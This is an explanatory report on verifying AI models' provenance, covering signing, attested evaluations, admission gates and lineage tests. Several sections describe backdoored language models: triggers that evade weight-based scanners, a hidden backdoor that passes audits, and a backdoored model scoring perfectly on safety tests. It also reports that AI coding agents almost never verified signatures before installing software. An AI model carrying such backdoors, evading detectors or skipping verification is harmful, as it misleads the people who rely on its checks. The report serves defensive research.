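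The scanner missed about 12% of the backdoors in the test. If one model in 100 had a backdoor like those, a clean scan would reduce the chance that a given model has one to about one in 800. But an attacker could use a different kind of backdoor. The scanner works mainly on fixed triggers and may miss triggers that depend on context.

It also relies on the model outputting what it memorised, which may be rare. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. When the researchers sampled 512 texts from the model without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor.

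Khilar's own method doesn't run the suspect model at all. It compares a fine-tuned model with the trusted base model it came from:

1. Subtract the base model's weights from the suspect's to find what fine-tuning changed.
2. For each token *t* in the vocabulary, calculate a score s(t) for how strongly the changes in the early layers act on that token.
3. Calculate the same score for several clean fine-tunes of the same base model, and standardise:

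z(t) = ( s(t) − average clean score for t ) / ( standard deviation of the clean scores for t )

4. Discard punctuation and short fragments, and report the token with the highest z.

The third step is necessary because fine-tuning tends to amplify the same tokens whether or not there is a backdoor. When the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", the method returned "ledger". It found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors in the main test, but with a sample that small, the true miss rate could still be nearly 20%.

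An attacker who knows the method can defeat it. When Khilar trained models to learn the backdoor while keeping this score low, the method recovered none of the triggers. The backdoor still worked every time, and the models were just as accurate on ordinary questions.

The method is also a poor fit for Tern-7B, whose publisher trained it from scratch, so there is no trusted base model to compare it with. It would suit a fine-tuned version better, but Khilar tested it only on models with up to about half a billion parameters. Another weights-only detector that Khilar cites had a perfect AUC of 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters but only 0.65 on models with 7 billion. (AUC measures how well a detector separates bad models from good ones, and guessing scores 0.5.)

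A backdoor may be easier to notice when it activates. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports near-perfect detection of a complex trigger on which two standard detectors did little better than chance. It also reports perfect detection on a model trained to evade detectors that examine internal activity. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites similar success with simple probes of a model's internal activity, but warns that they may fail on other model families or against an attacker who trains the backdoor to avoid them. A hospital could run such a monitor alongside Tern-7B without knowing the trigger, but it would then be relying on the monitor at every use rather than on evidence that the model was clean.

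### Proving that a test gave a score

A publisher can also offer test results as evidence for claim 5, and an attested evaluation lets a user check that those results are genuine. South, Camuto and colleagues proposed doing this with zero-knowledge proofs in 2024, so that a company could prove a score for a model whose weights it keeps secret. *Attestable Audits* (2025) runs the test inside a trusted execution environment instead, which can keep both the weights and the questions confidential. With secure hardware, the signed statement would look something like this:

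result = Sign( H(weights), H(test questions), H(scoring program), score )

The digests prevent the publisher from testing one model and releasing another or quietly dropping the questions that the model failed. Anybody can rerun a public test on Tern-7B, so an attested evaluation would be more useful for a test whose questions an auditor wants to keep secret to stop publishers from training on them.

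However, the statement proves only that these weights got this score on these questions. A backdoored Tern-7B could get a perfect score on 10,000 safety questions if none of them contained the trigger, and the attestation would still be accurate. Khilar's backdoored models answered about 88% of ordinary questions correctly, much like clean models. When the trigger appeared, they almost always agreed with a wrong answer the user suggested.

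More thorough tests may also miss a backdoor. Draganov and colleagues made a model favour Catholicism when a prompt mentioned Ronald Reagan, then audited it with Petri, a tool in which one model interrogates another. The model's Petri scores barely differed from those of a clean model. Direct questioning raised suspicion in every evaluation of models with an unconditional preference for Reagan, compared with 30% for the clean model. It was substantially less effective on the backdoored models.

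Cryptography can't establish whether a test was suitable, so somebody has to judge that. A buyer can at least make that judgement if the attestation includes the test's name and version, but not if it contains only a phrase like "passed our security review".

### What the record is good for afterwards

A training record is more useful for claim 5 once somebody has found a backdoor. Suppose a user discovers in 2028 that Tern-7B produces gibberish after a certain phrase. The publisher can search D for the phrase, find the poisoned documents and see which websites they came from. Other publishers that used the same web crawl can search their own data for the same documents. Without a record of what went into the model, the publisher might not know which version of D to search.

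Tan and colleagues similarly argue that good audit trails make incidents involving deployed models faster to investigate. A signed training record also commits Tern-7B's publisher to the data it declared, so the publisher can't later claim to have used other data.

The record may also help to establish who planted the poison. An outsider could have planted poisoned documents that came from a public crawl, but that explanation is much less plausible if the documents appear only in material the publisher wrote itself. A dishonest publisher could still post the poison on an obscure website and then collect it along with its other data, and its record would look the same as an innocent publisher's.

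Souly and colleagues note that attackers have to choose their poison first, and defenders can then examine the data and the model with any methods they have developed since. Only the publisher and its auditors can inspect D if it is confidential, but other people can too if it is public.

Searching D wouldn't reveal a trait passed from one model to another through harmless-looking data. The number sequences from Dubiński and colleagues contain neither the trigger nor the behaviour, so an investigator would have no phrase to search for. They would have to examine the model that generated the sequences, which is possible only if the publisher recorded which model it was and somebody still has a copy.

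## Deciding whether to accept a model

A company has to decide whether a downloaded copy of Tern-7B may run on its machines. A company that downloads models every week can't debate each one, so it needs rules that software can apply. Tan and colleagues would put these rules in their admission gate, which a model has to pass before the company fine-tunes or deploys it.

### The order of the checks

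The gate works through these steps:

1. It checks the file formats and refuses to load any file that could run code on loading.
2. It verifies signatures and provenance, if the model came with any.
3. It scans the model files and software packages for malicious code.
4. For high-risk models, it can also take in reports from tools that watch the model while it runs, if the company has such tools.
5. It allows, quarantines or blocks the model, and writes a machine-readable record of the reasons.

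The format check has to come first because opening some files is dangerous. A file in Python's pickle format is a list of instructions for rebuilding objects in memory, and the instructions can include calling any function on the machine, so loading the file to see whether it is safe may itself do harm. A safetensors file has a header that lists the name, type, shape and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves, and loading it only reads this data. The gate should read the header rather than rely on the file's name, since anybody can rename a pickle file.

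A safe weight format doesn't make a model's folder safe, because the folder may also contain code for custom layers, and the model may need packages from elsewhere. Scanners look for malicious code in these places. Tan and colleagues mention ModelScan, an open-source scanner for model files, and MALHUG, a research system that extracts scripts from models and datasets and analyses what they would do.

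Even a good scanner will raise a lot of false alarms if malicious models are rare. Suppose one model in 1,000 is malicious, and a scanner catches all of those but wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. The company will see about ten false alarms for every real one. That is a good reason to quarantine flagged models, so a person can look at them before anyone rejects them.

Tan and colleagues have planned an evaluation of the gate but have no results yet. They intend to recreate a past attack on PyTorch's software packages and run the gate on malicious files collected from Hugging Face and on models with deliberate backdoors. They also plan to measure delays, false alarms on clean models, and how often people ask for exceptions. They concede that the gate depends on adoption and won't stop every attacker who adapts to it.

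### What a policy has to name

Anyone with a Google account can get a valid Sigstore signature, so a gate that checks only for a valid signature will accept almost any model. CoSAI therefore tells users to check the signer's identity and any further claims against a written policy.

For Tern-7B, the policy might look like this:

| What the policy names | Entry for Tern-7B | What the gate could accept without it |
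|---|---|---|
| Identity | releases@tern.example, confirmed by Google | A copy signed by a stranger |
| Version | The digest of the current release | An old release with a known flaw, or a forgery signed from a stolen account |
| Builder | The publisher's release workflow, on a platform whose SLSA level the company has checked | Genuine provenance from somebody else's build |
| Formats | Safetensors only, with no custom code | Code that runs on loading |
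| Required claims | Digests of the training code and dataset, and a recent scan report, each with an accepted signer | A signature that covers the files and nothing else |

The version entry is easy to forget. Last year's Tern-7B still has a valid signature from the right publisher, so an outsider could offer it in place of this year's. The company has to get the current digest from a source the outsider doesn't control and update the entry with each release.

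A policy also has to distinguish missing evidence from evidence that fails a check. If Tern-7B arrives without a scan report, the company can run its own scan. If a file doesn't match its digest, the company should download it again, and block the model if the second copy fails too. CoSAI suggests that hubs could reject folders containing files that the signed manifest doesn't list, and a company can apply the same rule.

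Even a detailed policy can pass a bad file, as it would have with the TanStack packages. A stricter policy could require evidence about the source code, but few companies could check all of this for every component they use. SLSA therefore describes a shortcut called a verification summary attestation. A verifier the company trusts examines the evidence once and signs a short statement of its conclusion. The company's policy then only has to name the verifier, but a mistake by that verifier will affect every company that relies on it.

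### Tern-7B with full evidence

Suppose Tern-7B arrives from the publisher's own account with its model.sig file, build provenance, signed training claims and a scan report.

1. The weight files are genuine safetensors files, and the folder contains no custom code.
2. The signer is releases@tern.example, every file matches the manifest, and the digest is the one in the policy. The provenance names the accepted builder, and the training claims include the root of dataset D.
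3. The company's scanner finds nothing, in agreement with the publisher's report.
4. The gate allows the model. It records the digest, the signer, the version of the policy, and the versions of the scanners.

This should take a few minutes at most, mostly for hashing and scanning. If a scanner maker later announces that one version missed a certain kind of malware, the company can use the records to find every model it admitted after scanning it with that version.

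Passing the gate shows only that the files are the publisher's and that the scanner found no malicious code in them. The signed training claims may still be false. The policy could require stronger evidence, such as a report from secure hardware or a replay check, but it should do so only if some publisher can supply it, because otherwise staff will request an exception for every model.

### An unsigned copy in pickle format

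Now suppose an engineer finds "Tern-7B-fast" under an unfamiliar account. It has no signature, and its weights are in a pickle file. Tan and colleagues work through a similar case:

1. The gate detects the pickle file and refuses to load it.
2. There is no signature to verify.
3. The scanner extracts any scripts from the file without running them and inspects them.
4. The gate quarantines the model. The record lists the missing claims, what the scanner found, and what would fix the problem, such as a signature or a copy in an accepted format.

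The company might also load the file in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and watch what it does. If the file starts unexpected programs or tries to contact an outside server, the gate blocks it. Seeing nothing suspicious is only weak evidence that the file is safe, because malicious code can wait a week before acting or stay inactive when it detects a sandbox.

Converting the file to safetensors would remove the code, but the weights would still come from a stranger. They could have been fine-tuned to behave badly, and the converted file would still pass the format check. I would not release the model from quarantine just because it had been converted. The engineer should download the signed original, unless "fast" refers to a change the company needs.

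How suspicious the missing signature should look depends on how many honest publishers sign their models.

### What the company can enforce alone

The company doesn't need the publisher's help to ban unsafe formats, run scanners or limit what the model can do once it is running. Tan and colleagues recommend giving a model only the permissions it needs, controlling its network access, restricting which files it can read and write, and keeping central logs. If malicious code gets past the scanner, these measures make it harder for the code to steal data or spread.

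These measures do much less against a model that gives bad answers. For example, a hospital's copy of Tern-7B could have a backdoor that makes it recommend the wrong dose whenever a certain phrase appears. The backdoor would need no network access to do harm, and scanning can't reliably find it. The company's own checks also can't establish what data the publisher used.

### Testing whether two models are related

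The company can sometimes find out which model another was derived from, even if the publisher discloses nothing. Suppose a second publisher releases Skua-7B and claims to have trained it from scratch. If Skua-7B is a fine-tuned version of Tern-7B, it may have inherited Tern-7B's flaws, and its publisher may be breaking Tern-7B's licence. The hub's records are little help, because over 60% of the models on Hugging Face don't document a parent, according to a finding cited in *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026).

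Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, test whether two models started from separate random weights. Each layer of a network contains thousands of hidden units, and their order is arbitrary. Unit 17 in one model has no reason to resemble unit 17 in an unrelated model, but fine-tuning mostly leaves the units where they were. The test uses this as follows:

1. Take the same layer from both models and compare every unit in one with every unit in the other.
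2. Pair the units so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
3. Measure how closely the pairing follows the original order, using the Spearman rank correlation:

r = 1 − 6 Σ (π(i) − i)² / ( h(h² − 1) )

4. Convert r to a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the models were unrelated, and combine the p-values from all the layers.

Here h is the number of units, and π(i) is the unit in the second model that the test pairs with unit i in the first. With four units, pairing each unit with the one of the same number gives r = 1. Pairing units 1, 2, 3 and 4 with 3, 1, 4 and 2 gives squared differences of 4, 1, 1 and 4, so r = 1 − 60/60 = 0.

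Zhu and colleagues tried this on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same architecture. The test identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for the computer to represent. One of the models had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, starting from its parent's weights. The tester sets the rate of false accusations by choosing a threshold for p, and guaranteeing that rate requires assumptions about the training of only one of the two models. Tern-7B's publisher could therefore test Skua-7B without trusting any claims from Skua-7B's publisher.

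However, Skua-7B's publisher can defeat the test by shuffling the hidden units, which doesn't change the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues designed a second version for this case. In many language models, each hidden unit has two sets of incoming weights, and anyone who shuffles one set has to shuffle the other the same way. The second version pairs one model's units with the other's twice, once using each set of weights, and checks whether the pairings agree. It also works on models with different architectures, and it still detected the relationship after the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch. It doesn't give an exact error rate, although its results on the 141 unrelated pairs looked like ordinary p-values.

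Neither version shows which model came first, or whether both came from a third. The 2026 paper *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* addresses the related problem of rejecting false claims of direct descent, and reports an AUC of 0.977 on the Llama 3 family. Distillation is a bigger gap, because Zhu and colleagues count Skua-7B and Tern-7B as independent if Skua-7B started from its own random weights and learned from Tern-7B's answers.

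For routine checks before accepting a model, Bin Adil and Aamir's free tool may be more practical. It reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a seven-billion-parameter model, compares samples with 37 known base models, and takes about two minutes without a GPU. In their test, it identified the right parent for all 13 derived models and made no false accusations in 107 comparisons with wrong parents. With so few test cases, the true miss rate could still be about 20%, and the false accusation rate nearly 3%. The tool gives no verdict when the evidence is weak, which seems right because a false accusation could harm a publisher.

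### Testing against a known training run

These tests need both models' weights. If Skua-7B is available only as an online service, Tern-7B's publisher can use the method in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Like the memory test from Choi and colleagues, it relies on models gradually forgetting what they trained on. The publisher measures how much probability Skua-7B assigns to passages from D, subtracts an unrelated model's score to allow for passages that are easy to predict, and checks whether the results are higher for passages Tern-7B saw later in training. If the publisher shuffled D before training, an unrelated model should show no such pattern.

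The correlation is typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many passages. A correlation of 0.02 across 78,000 passages would occur by chance about once in 100 million tries. Kuditipudi and colleagues used that many passages, or five million tokens at 64 tokens per passage, for models based on OLMo. They tested more than 40 fine-tuned models and got p-values of about 10⁻⁸ or less for all but six. The three models on which the test failed most clearly had become much worse at predicting ordinary text, so hiding their origin this way would have left their makers with a worse model.

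| Test | What the tester needs | False accusations | Missed relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, exact version | Both models' weights, with the same architecture | At a rate the tester sets | None of 69, but shuffling the units defeats it |
| Zhu and colleagues, second version | Both models' weights | No exact guarantee | None of 69 |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues | Answers from the suspect model, and the order of the known model's training data | At a rate the tester sets, if the data was shuffled | Six of more than 40 at a threshold of about 10⁻⁸ |
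| Bin Adil and Aamir | Part of the suspect's weights, and a database of base models | None of 107 | None of 13 |

Kuditipudi and colleagues also found an apparent error in a published training claim. According to its documentation, pythia-2.8b-deduped, a model that researchers often use, was trained on a dataset with the duplicates removed. The test instead matched the model to the version of the dataset with duplicates (p = 10⁻⁶⁰).

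Tern-7B's publisher could let others test claim 3 in the same way by revealing the order in which the model was trained on part of D, such as its Wikipedia articles. A dishonest publisher could sort the articles by how well the finished model has memorized them and present that as the training order, so the publisher would have to commit to the order before training. The test wouldn't reveal whether the publisher had also trained the model on benchmark B.

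### The dispute over Solar Open 100B

On January 1, 2026, Seokhyun Ko, who runs a Korean AI company, publicly accused a competitor, Upstage, of deriving its Solar Open 100B model from GLM-4.5-Air, made by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Upstage was competing in a government programme that required models trained from scratch. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, Ko's evidence was that parts of the two models' LayerNorm parameters, which scale the numbers passing through each layer, were 96.8% similar.

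Upstage's chief executive, Sunghoon Kim, replied that these parameters would look similar in any two models. The arithmetic supports this, because cosine similarity measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and lists of positive numbers close to 1 nearly always do. The lists (1, 1.2, 0.9) and (1.1, 0.8, 1) have a cosine similarity of 97%, although the second list is lowest where the first is highest. A score like Ko's is meaningful only when compared with the scores of models known to be unrelated, which is why Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reports both.

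The day after the accusation, Upstage held a livestreamed public session and showed its training logs and checkpoints to about 70 people from industry and government, according to Digital Today. On January 3, Ko apologised for going public before checking further.

Upstage could respond within a day because it had kept its records. But logs are a publisher's own account. An independent expert could have provided stronger evidence by replaying some of the earliest training steps from the random starting weights, or by running the second test from Zhu and colleagues on the two models.

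## How many publishers and hubs attest, and what raises the number

A missing signature is a warning only if honest publishers usually sign. In 2023, hardly any publishers on Hugging Face did. Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024), in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, counted signatures on that site and on three registries, the equivalent of hubs for ordinary software:

| Registry | What it distributes | Approach to signing | Signed in 2023 | Valid, among those signed |
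|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central | Java packages | Required since 2005 | 97.1% | 72.9% |
| Docker Hub | Container images (programs packed with everything they need to run) | Optional, with a dedicated tool | 1.0% | 100% |
| PyPI | Python packages | Discouraged from 2018, ended in May 2023 | 0.2% | 48.4% |
| Hugging Face | AI models | Optional, with no stated policy | 0.1% | 23.9% |

Publishers on Hugging Face can sign commits, which are recorded sets of changes to a model's folder. In the 2023 sample, they signed about 1,240 of 2.02 million commits. Only 296 of those signatures were valid, or about one for every 6,800 commits. Schorlemmer and colleagues couldn't find out why the others failed because Hugging Face doesn't publish its users' keys. A signed commit is also weaker evidence than a signature on the whole folder, since it covers one set of changes and the next may be unsigned.

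Nobody seems to have published a newer count for Hugging Face, although searching the site for signature files wouldn't be hard. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, found 2,942,466 public models there, so publishers would have to sign about 2,900 of them to reach 0.1%. But only 97,940 of them had more than 100 downloads. If a few large publishers like IBM sign everything they release, they may protect many users while barely changing the percentage of signed models, so a count weighted by downloads would be more informative.

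### Rules, tools and attacks

Schorlemmer and colleagues also investigated why the registries differed so much. They couldn't randomly assign publishers to registries with different rules, so they ran a quasi-experiment, which uses differences that already exist. They compared the registries with one another, and compared daily signing rates before and after certain events, assuming that any effect would appear within six months. Any effect of a registry's rule change should appear only in that registry, whereas any effect of a famous attack should appear as a rise in signing across several.

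The registries' decisions seemed to matter most. Signing on PyPI fell after March 2018, when PyPI removed the parts of its interface that encouraged it. Signing on Docker Hub rose after a September 2019 update made information about images more visible. Neither the SolarWinds attack of 2020 nor a break-in at Docker Hub had a statistically significant effect on signing, although the break-in forced more than 100,000 users to secure their accounts.

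Dedicated tools went with better signatures but not with more of them. Docker Hub's tool checks each signature as it creates it, so publishers can't upload a bad one. On Maven Central and PyPI, they manage their own keys, and more than 99% of the invalid signatures in 2023 were due to problems with the keys, such as keys that had expired or that nobody could find. (The researchers count a signature as invalid if the key has expired since, which is harsh on old releases.)

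The study assumes that publishers behave similarly on all four sites apart from the factors under study. This is doubtful for Hugging Face, where many uploaders are researchers with little reason to follow secure engineering practices. The study's before-and-after tests excluded Hugging Face because it had so few signatures. PyPI's change in 2018 also coincided with a significant change on Docker Hub, which it shouldn't have affected. The finding about attacks depends partly on the study's strict 1% threshold. Three of the six tests gave an adjusted p-value of 0.021, which would pass at the more usual 5%.

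The most important gap is that Maven Central introduced its signing requirement ten years before the data starts, so we can't compare signing rates before and after it. But a later study makes it unlikely that Java developers sign just because they like to. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) found the required kind of signature on 99% of the Maven Central packages in three samples, but the newer, optional Sigstore kind on only 0.1% of those packages' releases.

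Schorlemmer and colleagues also argue that the first signature is the hardest. On Hugging Face, a commit had a 0.07% chance of being signed overall, but a 15.1% chance if an earlier commit to the same model was signed. This could mean that learning to sign is the main obstacle, or that a few publishers care about signing and most don't.

### What happened when signing became the default

PyPI stopped accepting the old signatures in 2023 and replaced them with attestations the next year. According to PyPI (2025), 17% of uploads in 2025 included an attestation. Attesting was optional, and most of the publishers who did it probably never made a decision about it.

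These publishers had already adopted "trusted publishing", in which an automated release job proves its identity to PyPI and receives a short-lived upload token. Publishers like this because they no longer need to store a password or a long-lived token. From late October 2024, the standard GitHub release job for trusted publishing also produced an attestation unless the publisher turned this off. Trail of Bits' *Attestations* estimates that about 20,000 packages could attest from then on without changing anything. Sigstore also credits the default for the rapid uptake.

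The default applies only to publishers who use trusted publishing, and they made a little over 20% of uploads in 2025. To get far beyond 17%, PyPI would need to either persuade more publishers to switch to trusted publishing or require attestations.

Attestation varies a lot across other registries. Santos-Grueiro estimates that 51.4% of popular npm packages have provenance, compared with 25.9% of packages chosen roughly at random. These figures cover only packages with at least four releases in about two and a half years, so they leave out abandoned projects. *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, a 2026 study of whether packages match their source code, counted 5,206 packages with attestations on crates.io, the Rust registry, and 1,799 on RubyGems.

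### NVIDIA, Kaggle and Hugging Face

Model hubs are at very different stages of adopting signing. Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalog. This was relatively easy because NVIDIA is both the publisher and the hub, so it could add signing to its own release process. The catalog marks these models with a "Signed" badge, and its command-line tool lists which models have a signed version.

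NVIDIA's example of the badge appears on a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. NVIDIA signed that copy, so the signature doesn't establish that the weights are the ones Meta released. Users also download NVIDIA's certificate from its catalog service, so a careful user should download it once and keep it in case an intruder later takes over the catalog.

OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a Kaggle prototype that could work for outside publishers. It signs each model automatically during upload, using the uploader's Kaggle account as the identity. The publisher uploads as usual, and the hub checks the signature and displays the result. The case study calls this both an integration and an experiment, but the features it lists are a prototype's, so it isn't evidence that Kaggle's models are generally signed.

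Automatic signing by hubs would probably raise the numbers more than anything publishers do by themselves. But the hub would sign any model uploaded to it, including one that somebody altered after training. Users would also have to trust the hub, because Kaggle could issue an identity in any user's name.

Hugging Face introduced trusted publishing on June 8, 2026, in *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN*, which compares it to the versions at PyPI and npm. According to Hugging Face's *Trusted Publishers*, the release job gets a token that lasts an hour and works for only one model. This is an improvement because most leaked tokens would expire before a thief tried them.

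However, the documentation doesn't describe any signature or attestation that users could verify. The site attributes the upload to a generic system user and links it to the job that sent it, but users have to trust Hugging Face's record of this. PyPI could have done the same. Trail of Bits explains that simply publishing which job uploaded each package would have required users to trust PyPI to report this honestly, and that Sigstore's certificates avoid that problem.

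PyPI had trusted publishing for about 18 months before it added attestations. Hugging Face now has trusted publishing, so it could add attestations too, and publishers who already use trusted publishing might not need to change anything. Hugging Face also accepts release jobs authenticated by a company's own identity system, which matters because few publishers train large models on GitHub's machines.

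### What to infer from a missing signature

Suppose that one model in 1,000 is malicious and that attackers sign 1% of their malicious models. How suspicious should a company be of an unsigned model? Let *m* be the share of models that are malicious, *a* the share of malicious models with a signature, and *s* the share of honest models with one. By Bayes' rule:

P(malicious | unsigned) = m(1 − a) / ( m(1 − a) + (1 − m)(1 − s) )

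In a hypothetical set of one million models, 1,000 are malicious, and 990 of those are unsigned. If only 0.1% of honest publishers sign, 998,001 honest models are also unsigned. An unsigned model then has about a 0.1% chance of being malicious, the same as a model picked at random from the full set. If 97% of honest publishers sign, only 29,970 honest models are unsigned, and the chance rises to 990 in 30,960, or about 3%.

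| Honest models with a signature | Similar real case | Chance that an unsigned model is malicious | Honest models refused if the company requires a signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Hugging Face, 2023 | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 17% | PyPI, 2025 | 0.12% | 83% |
| 51% | Popular npm packages, 2026 | 0.2% | 49% |
| 97% | Maven Central, 2023 | 3.2% | 3% |
| 99.9% | None of these registries | 50% | 0.1% |

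Most of the benefit comes when nearly all models are signed. Raising the share of signed models from almost zero to half only doubles the suspicion that a missing signature should raise, while going from 97% to 99.9% multiplies it by about 16. Even at 97%, about 97 of every 100 models the company refuses are honest, so it would do better to quarantine unsigned models than to block them.

Invalid signatures make this worse. If 97.1% of honest publishers sign but only 72.9% of their signatures are valid, as on Maven Central, then 71% of honest models have a valid signature. A company that accepted only models with valid signatures would refuse the other 29%, and a refused model would have a 0.34% chance of being malicious. So a hub that required signatures would also need to provide a signing tool that produces valid ones.

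The calculation also assumes that attackers don't respond. If companies start refusing unsigned models, attackers will sign theirs. If attackers signed half of their models, the 3% would fall to 1.6%, and half of the malicious models would get past the rule. A policy that names the expected signer avoids much of this problem, but only for publishers whose identity the company already knows and who always sign.

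A missing signature is already suspicious for some publishers. NVIDIA signs everything it publishes in NGC, so a recent model there that is attributed to NVIDIA but has no signature deserves investigation, regardless of whether other publishers sign their models.

### Comparing a publisher with its own past

The JavaScript package manager pnpm has applied this idea since November 2025 through an optional rule that blocks any release with weaker evidence than an earlier release of the same package, such as one that no longer has provenance. The rule still allows packages that have never had provenance. A similar rule for models would block an unsigned Tern-7B if the previous version was signed.

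Santos-Grueiro tested the rule on 1,000 popular packages and 997 recently updated ones. It prevented the latest version from installing in 1.6% of the popular cases and 7.6% of the others. Many of these failures occurred because honest maintainers had published a fix for an older version by hand. The rule blocked one such fix, a security update to the semver package, because it looked like an attack, and this caused 14 of the 16 failures among popular packages.

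The rule can catch an attack only if the package had evidence before the attack. In a census of npm attacks, 17.5% of the 1,654 packages did, but this figure is very uncertain because two attack campaigns account for about half of the packages. The rule would have caught at most 12% of the malicious versions. It would have missed 119 others that attackers published through the project's own trusted publisher, as in the TanStack attack.

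Santos-Grueiro also reconstructed 12 attacks in which somebody stole a maintainer's credentials. The rule flagged 17 of the 41 malicious releases, but for 15 of those, the attacker had enough access to have added the missing evidence and passed. Waiting a day before installing anything new would have kept out 36 of the 41, though a delay would probably help less with models.

The rule is still worth copying for models, because a company can use it now and it becomes more useful with every publisher that starts signing. The main lesson from npm is that publishers have to sign every release. If Tern-7B's publisher signs its main releases but forgets a small update, users will either go without the update or learn to ignore the warning.

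### Few users check

Signing does little good if nobody verifies the signatures, and the best available figure on this is bleak. Docker Hub's signing tool, the one with perfect signatures in 2023, also let users refuse unsigned images. Docker (2025) reported that fewer than 0.05% of image downloads used it. The feature was off by default, and an ordinary download never contacted the signature service. Docker (2026) gave the same figure and announced that the service would shut down completely on December 8, 2026. (It recommends newer tools, including Sigstore's, so this is partly a story of obsolete software.)

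A few users who verify signatures can protect everyone else, but only slowly. Suppose an outsider swaps the weights of Tern-7B and 0.05% of downloaders verify the signature. On average, the first check would come at the 2,000th download. If 1,000 people download the model before the publisher notices, the chance that any of them checks is 1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 39%. The chance may be lower if a few companies with automated systems account for most of the checks, as they could. Whoever finds the mismatch also has to report it instead of assuming that the download failed.

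PyPI has a similar problem. It verifies attestations when it receives them, but Trail of Bits pointed out in 2024 that pip and uv, the usual installation programs, did not verify them, which limited the immediate benefit. Trail of Bits called this unacceptable as a permanent arrangement and was working on a way to add verification to pip.

*Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) finds that publishers such as NVIDIA do sign their models, but that enforcement is still manual when a company downloads a model to run it. Red Hat ships a component that can verify signatures automatically on Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, but only for jobs that an administrator has labelled for checking.

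AI agents install a growing share of software, and they don't seem to check much either. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (2026) reports that assistants verified the signed release in none of the 192 trials where one was available. They checked in four of the 192 trials with an attestation, and in none of the 192 with all the types of evidence together. All the checks came from one model, Sonnet. The other models included the small Flash-Lite and one that ran locally, so stronger agents might do better.

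*Nothing Breaks* (2026) examined 9,659 changes that AI agents had made to files controlling software releases and automated builds. Only 23 mentioned a program for verifying signatures. Of those, none removed or weakened a check, and seven added one. This suggests that agents mostly leave verification as they find it, and usually there is none. This habit should be easier to fix in agents than in people, because a company can put the verification command in its agents' instructions or, better, in the download program they use.

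This weakens publishers' reason to sign. CoSAI argues that publishers with good security practices will win more trust and a larger market share, but a buyer who never verifies signatures can't tell a careful publisher from a careless one with a similar badge. Users, in turn, have little reason to set up verification when almost none of the models they download are signed. Automatic signing can get around this problem because it takes publishers almost no effort, so they need little reward for doing it.

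### Gaps in a model's ancestry

Many users run a model derived from another model, so they need evidence about every model in the chain. Suppose a user runs a quantized copy of a fine-tuned Tern-7B, and each of the three publishers has a 90% chance of documenting its work. If the publishers act independently, the chance of a complete record is 0.9³, or about 73%.

Today's rates are much lower than 90%. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that only 29.6% of 1,922,385 Hugging Face models had tags naming a base model, and 7.1% had tags naming a training dataset. Some of the others were trained from scratch and have no base model to name, so the 29.6% figure somewhat exaggerates the problem. The tags are also unsigned, and publishers don't have to prove them.

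*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) estimates that only 7% of downloads on Hugging Face go to models with two or more rounds of derivation. But after even one round, the publisher's signature may no longer match the model, as happens when a volunteer quantizes Tern-7B.

Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, asked whether users could check a quantized model by repeating the conversion that produced it. They examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories of GGUF files, the format that llama.cpp uses for quantized models. Of these, 198 contained model weights. For 148 of the 198, a user could probably get both the original weights and any calibration data used in the conversion. None of the 198 recorded the compiler, processor type or arithmetic settings used to produce the file, and the format has no field for them.

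The missing details turned out to be small. For four repositories that disclosed more than most, Liu and Tsai first tried to reproduce the files from the information on the model card. None of the 4-bit files matched. They then added two things:

- **The recipe.** The card gave only the name of a standard 4-bit format, but the publisher had stored some parts of the model more precisely than the standard recipe does.
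- **A compiler setting.** It determines whether the processor rounds once or twice when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third.

With both, seven of the eight files they tried matched the published versions bit for bit on an ordinary x86 computer. The eighth came from an older version of llama.cpp, and they never found the settings that produced it. They also needed the publisher's calibration file, because recomputing it from the same text gave slightly different numbers.

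The compiler setting that makes different machines give the same result raised the model's perplexity by 0.06%, which was too small to distinguish from chance. So there is little technical reason not to make quantized copies checkable. If llama.cpp recorded the settings in every file it wrote, volunteers would document their work automatically. There is already some evidence that building documentation into the process works, since 18 of the 19 model cards that named the llama.cpp version came from two publishers who use a standard template.

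A match would show only that the volunteer converted the original faithfully. Liu and Tsai note that it can't detect an attack in which someone designs the full-precision weights to misbehave after an honest conversion.

Automation helps less when publishers haven't written down the missing information. Erfan and colleagues used a free tool to generate a bill of materials for each of the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. The basic fields were always complete, but the fields about limitations, safety risks and environmental impact were often empty, because the tool can only collect what the publisher has already written. Similarly, a hub can sign files for a publisher but can't report which datasets the publisher used.

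A company can still verify the parts of a chain that have evidence. For the quantized Tern-7B, the company might confirm the original's signature and repeat the conversion, but treat the fine-tuning step in the middle as unknown.

### What browsers did for certificates

The web had a similar problem with certificate transparency, the public logging of the certificates that identify websites, which is useful only if nearly all certificates are logged. Santos-Grueiro notes that Chrome requires it for publicly trusted certificates. Certificate authorities had to take part because otherwise their certificates wouldn't work in the world's most popular browser. Website owners mostly didn't need to do anything, and the browser did the checking for its users.

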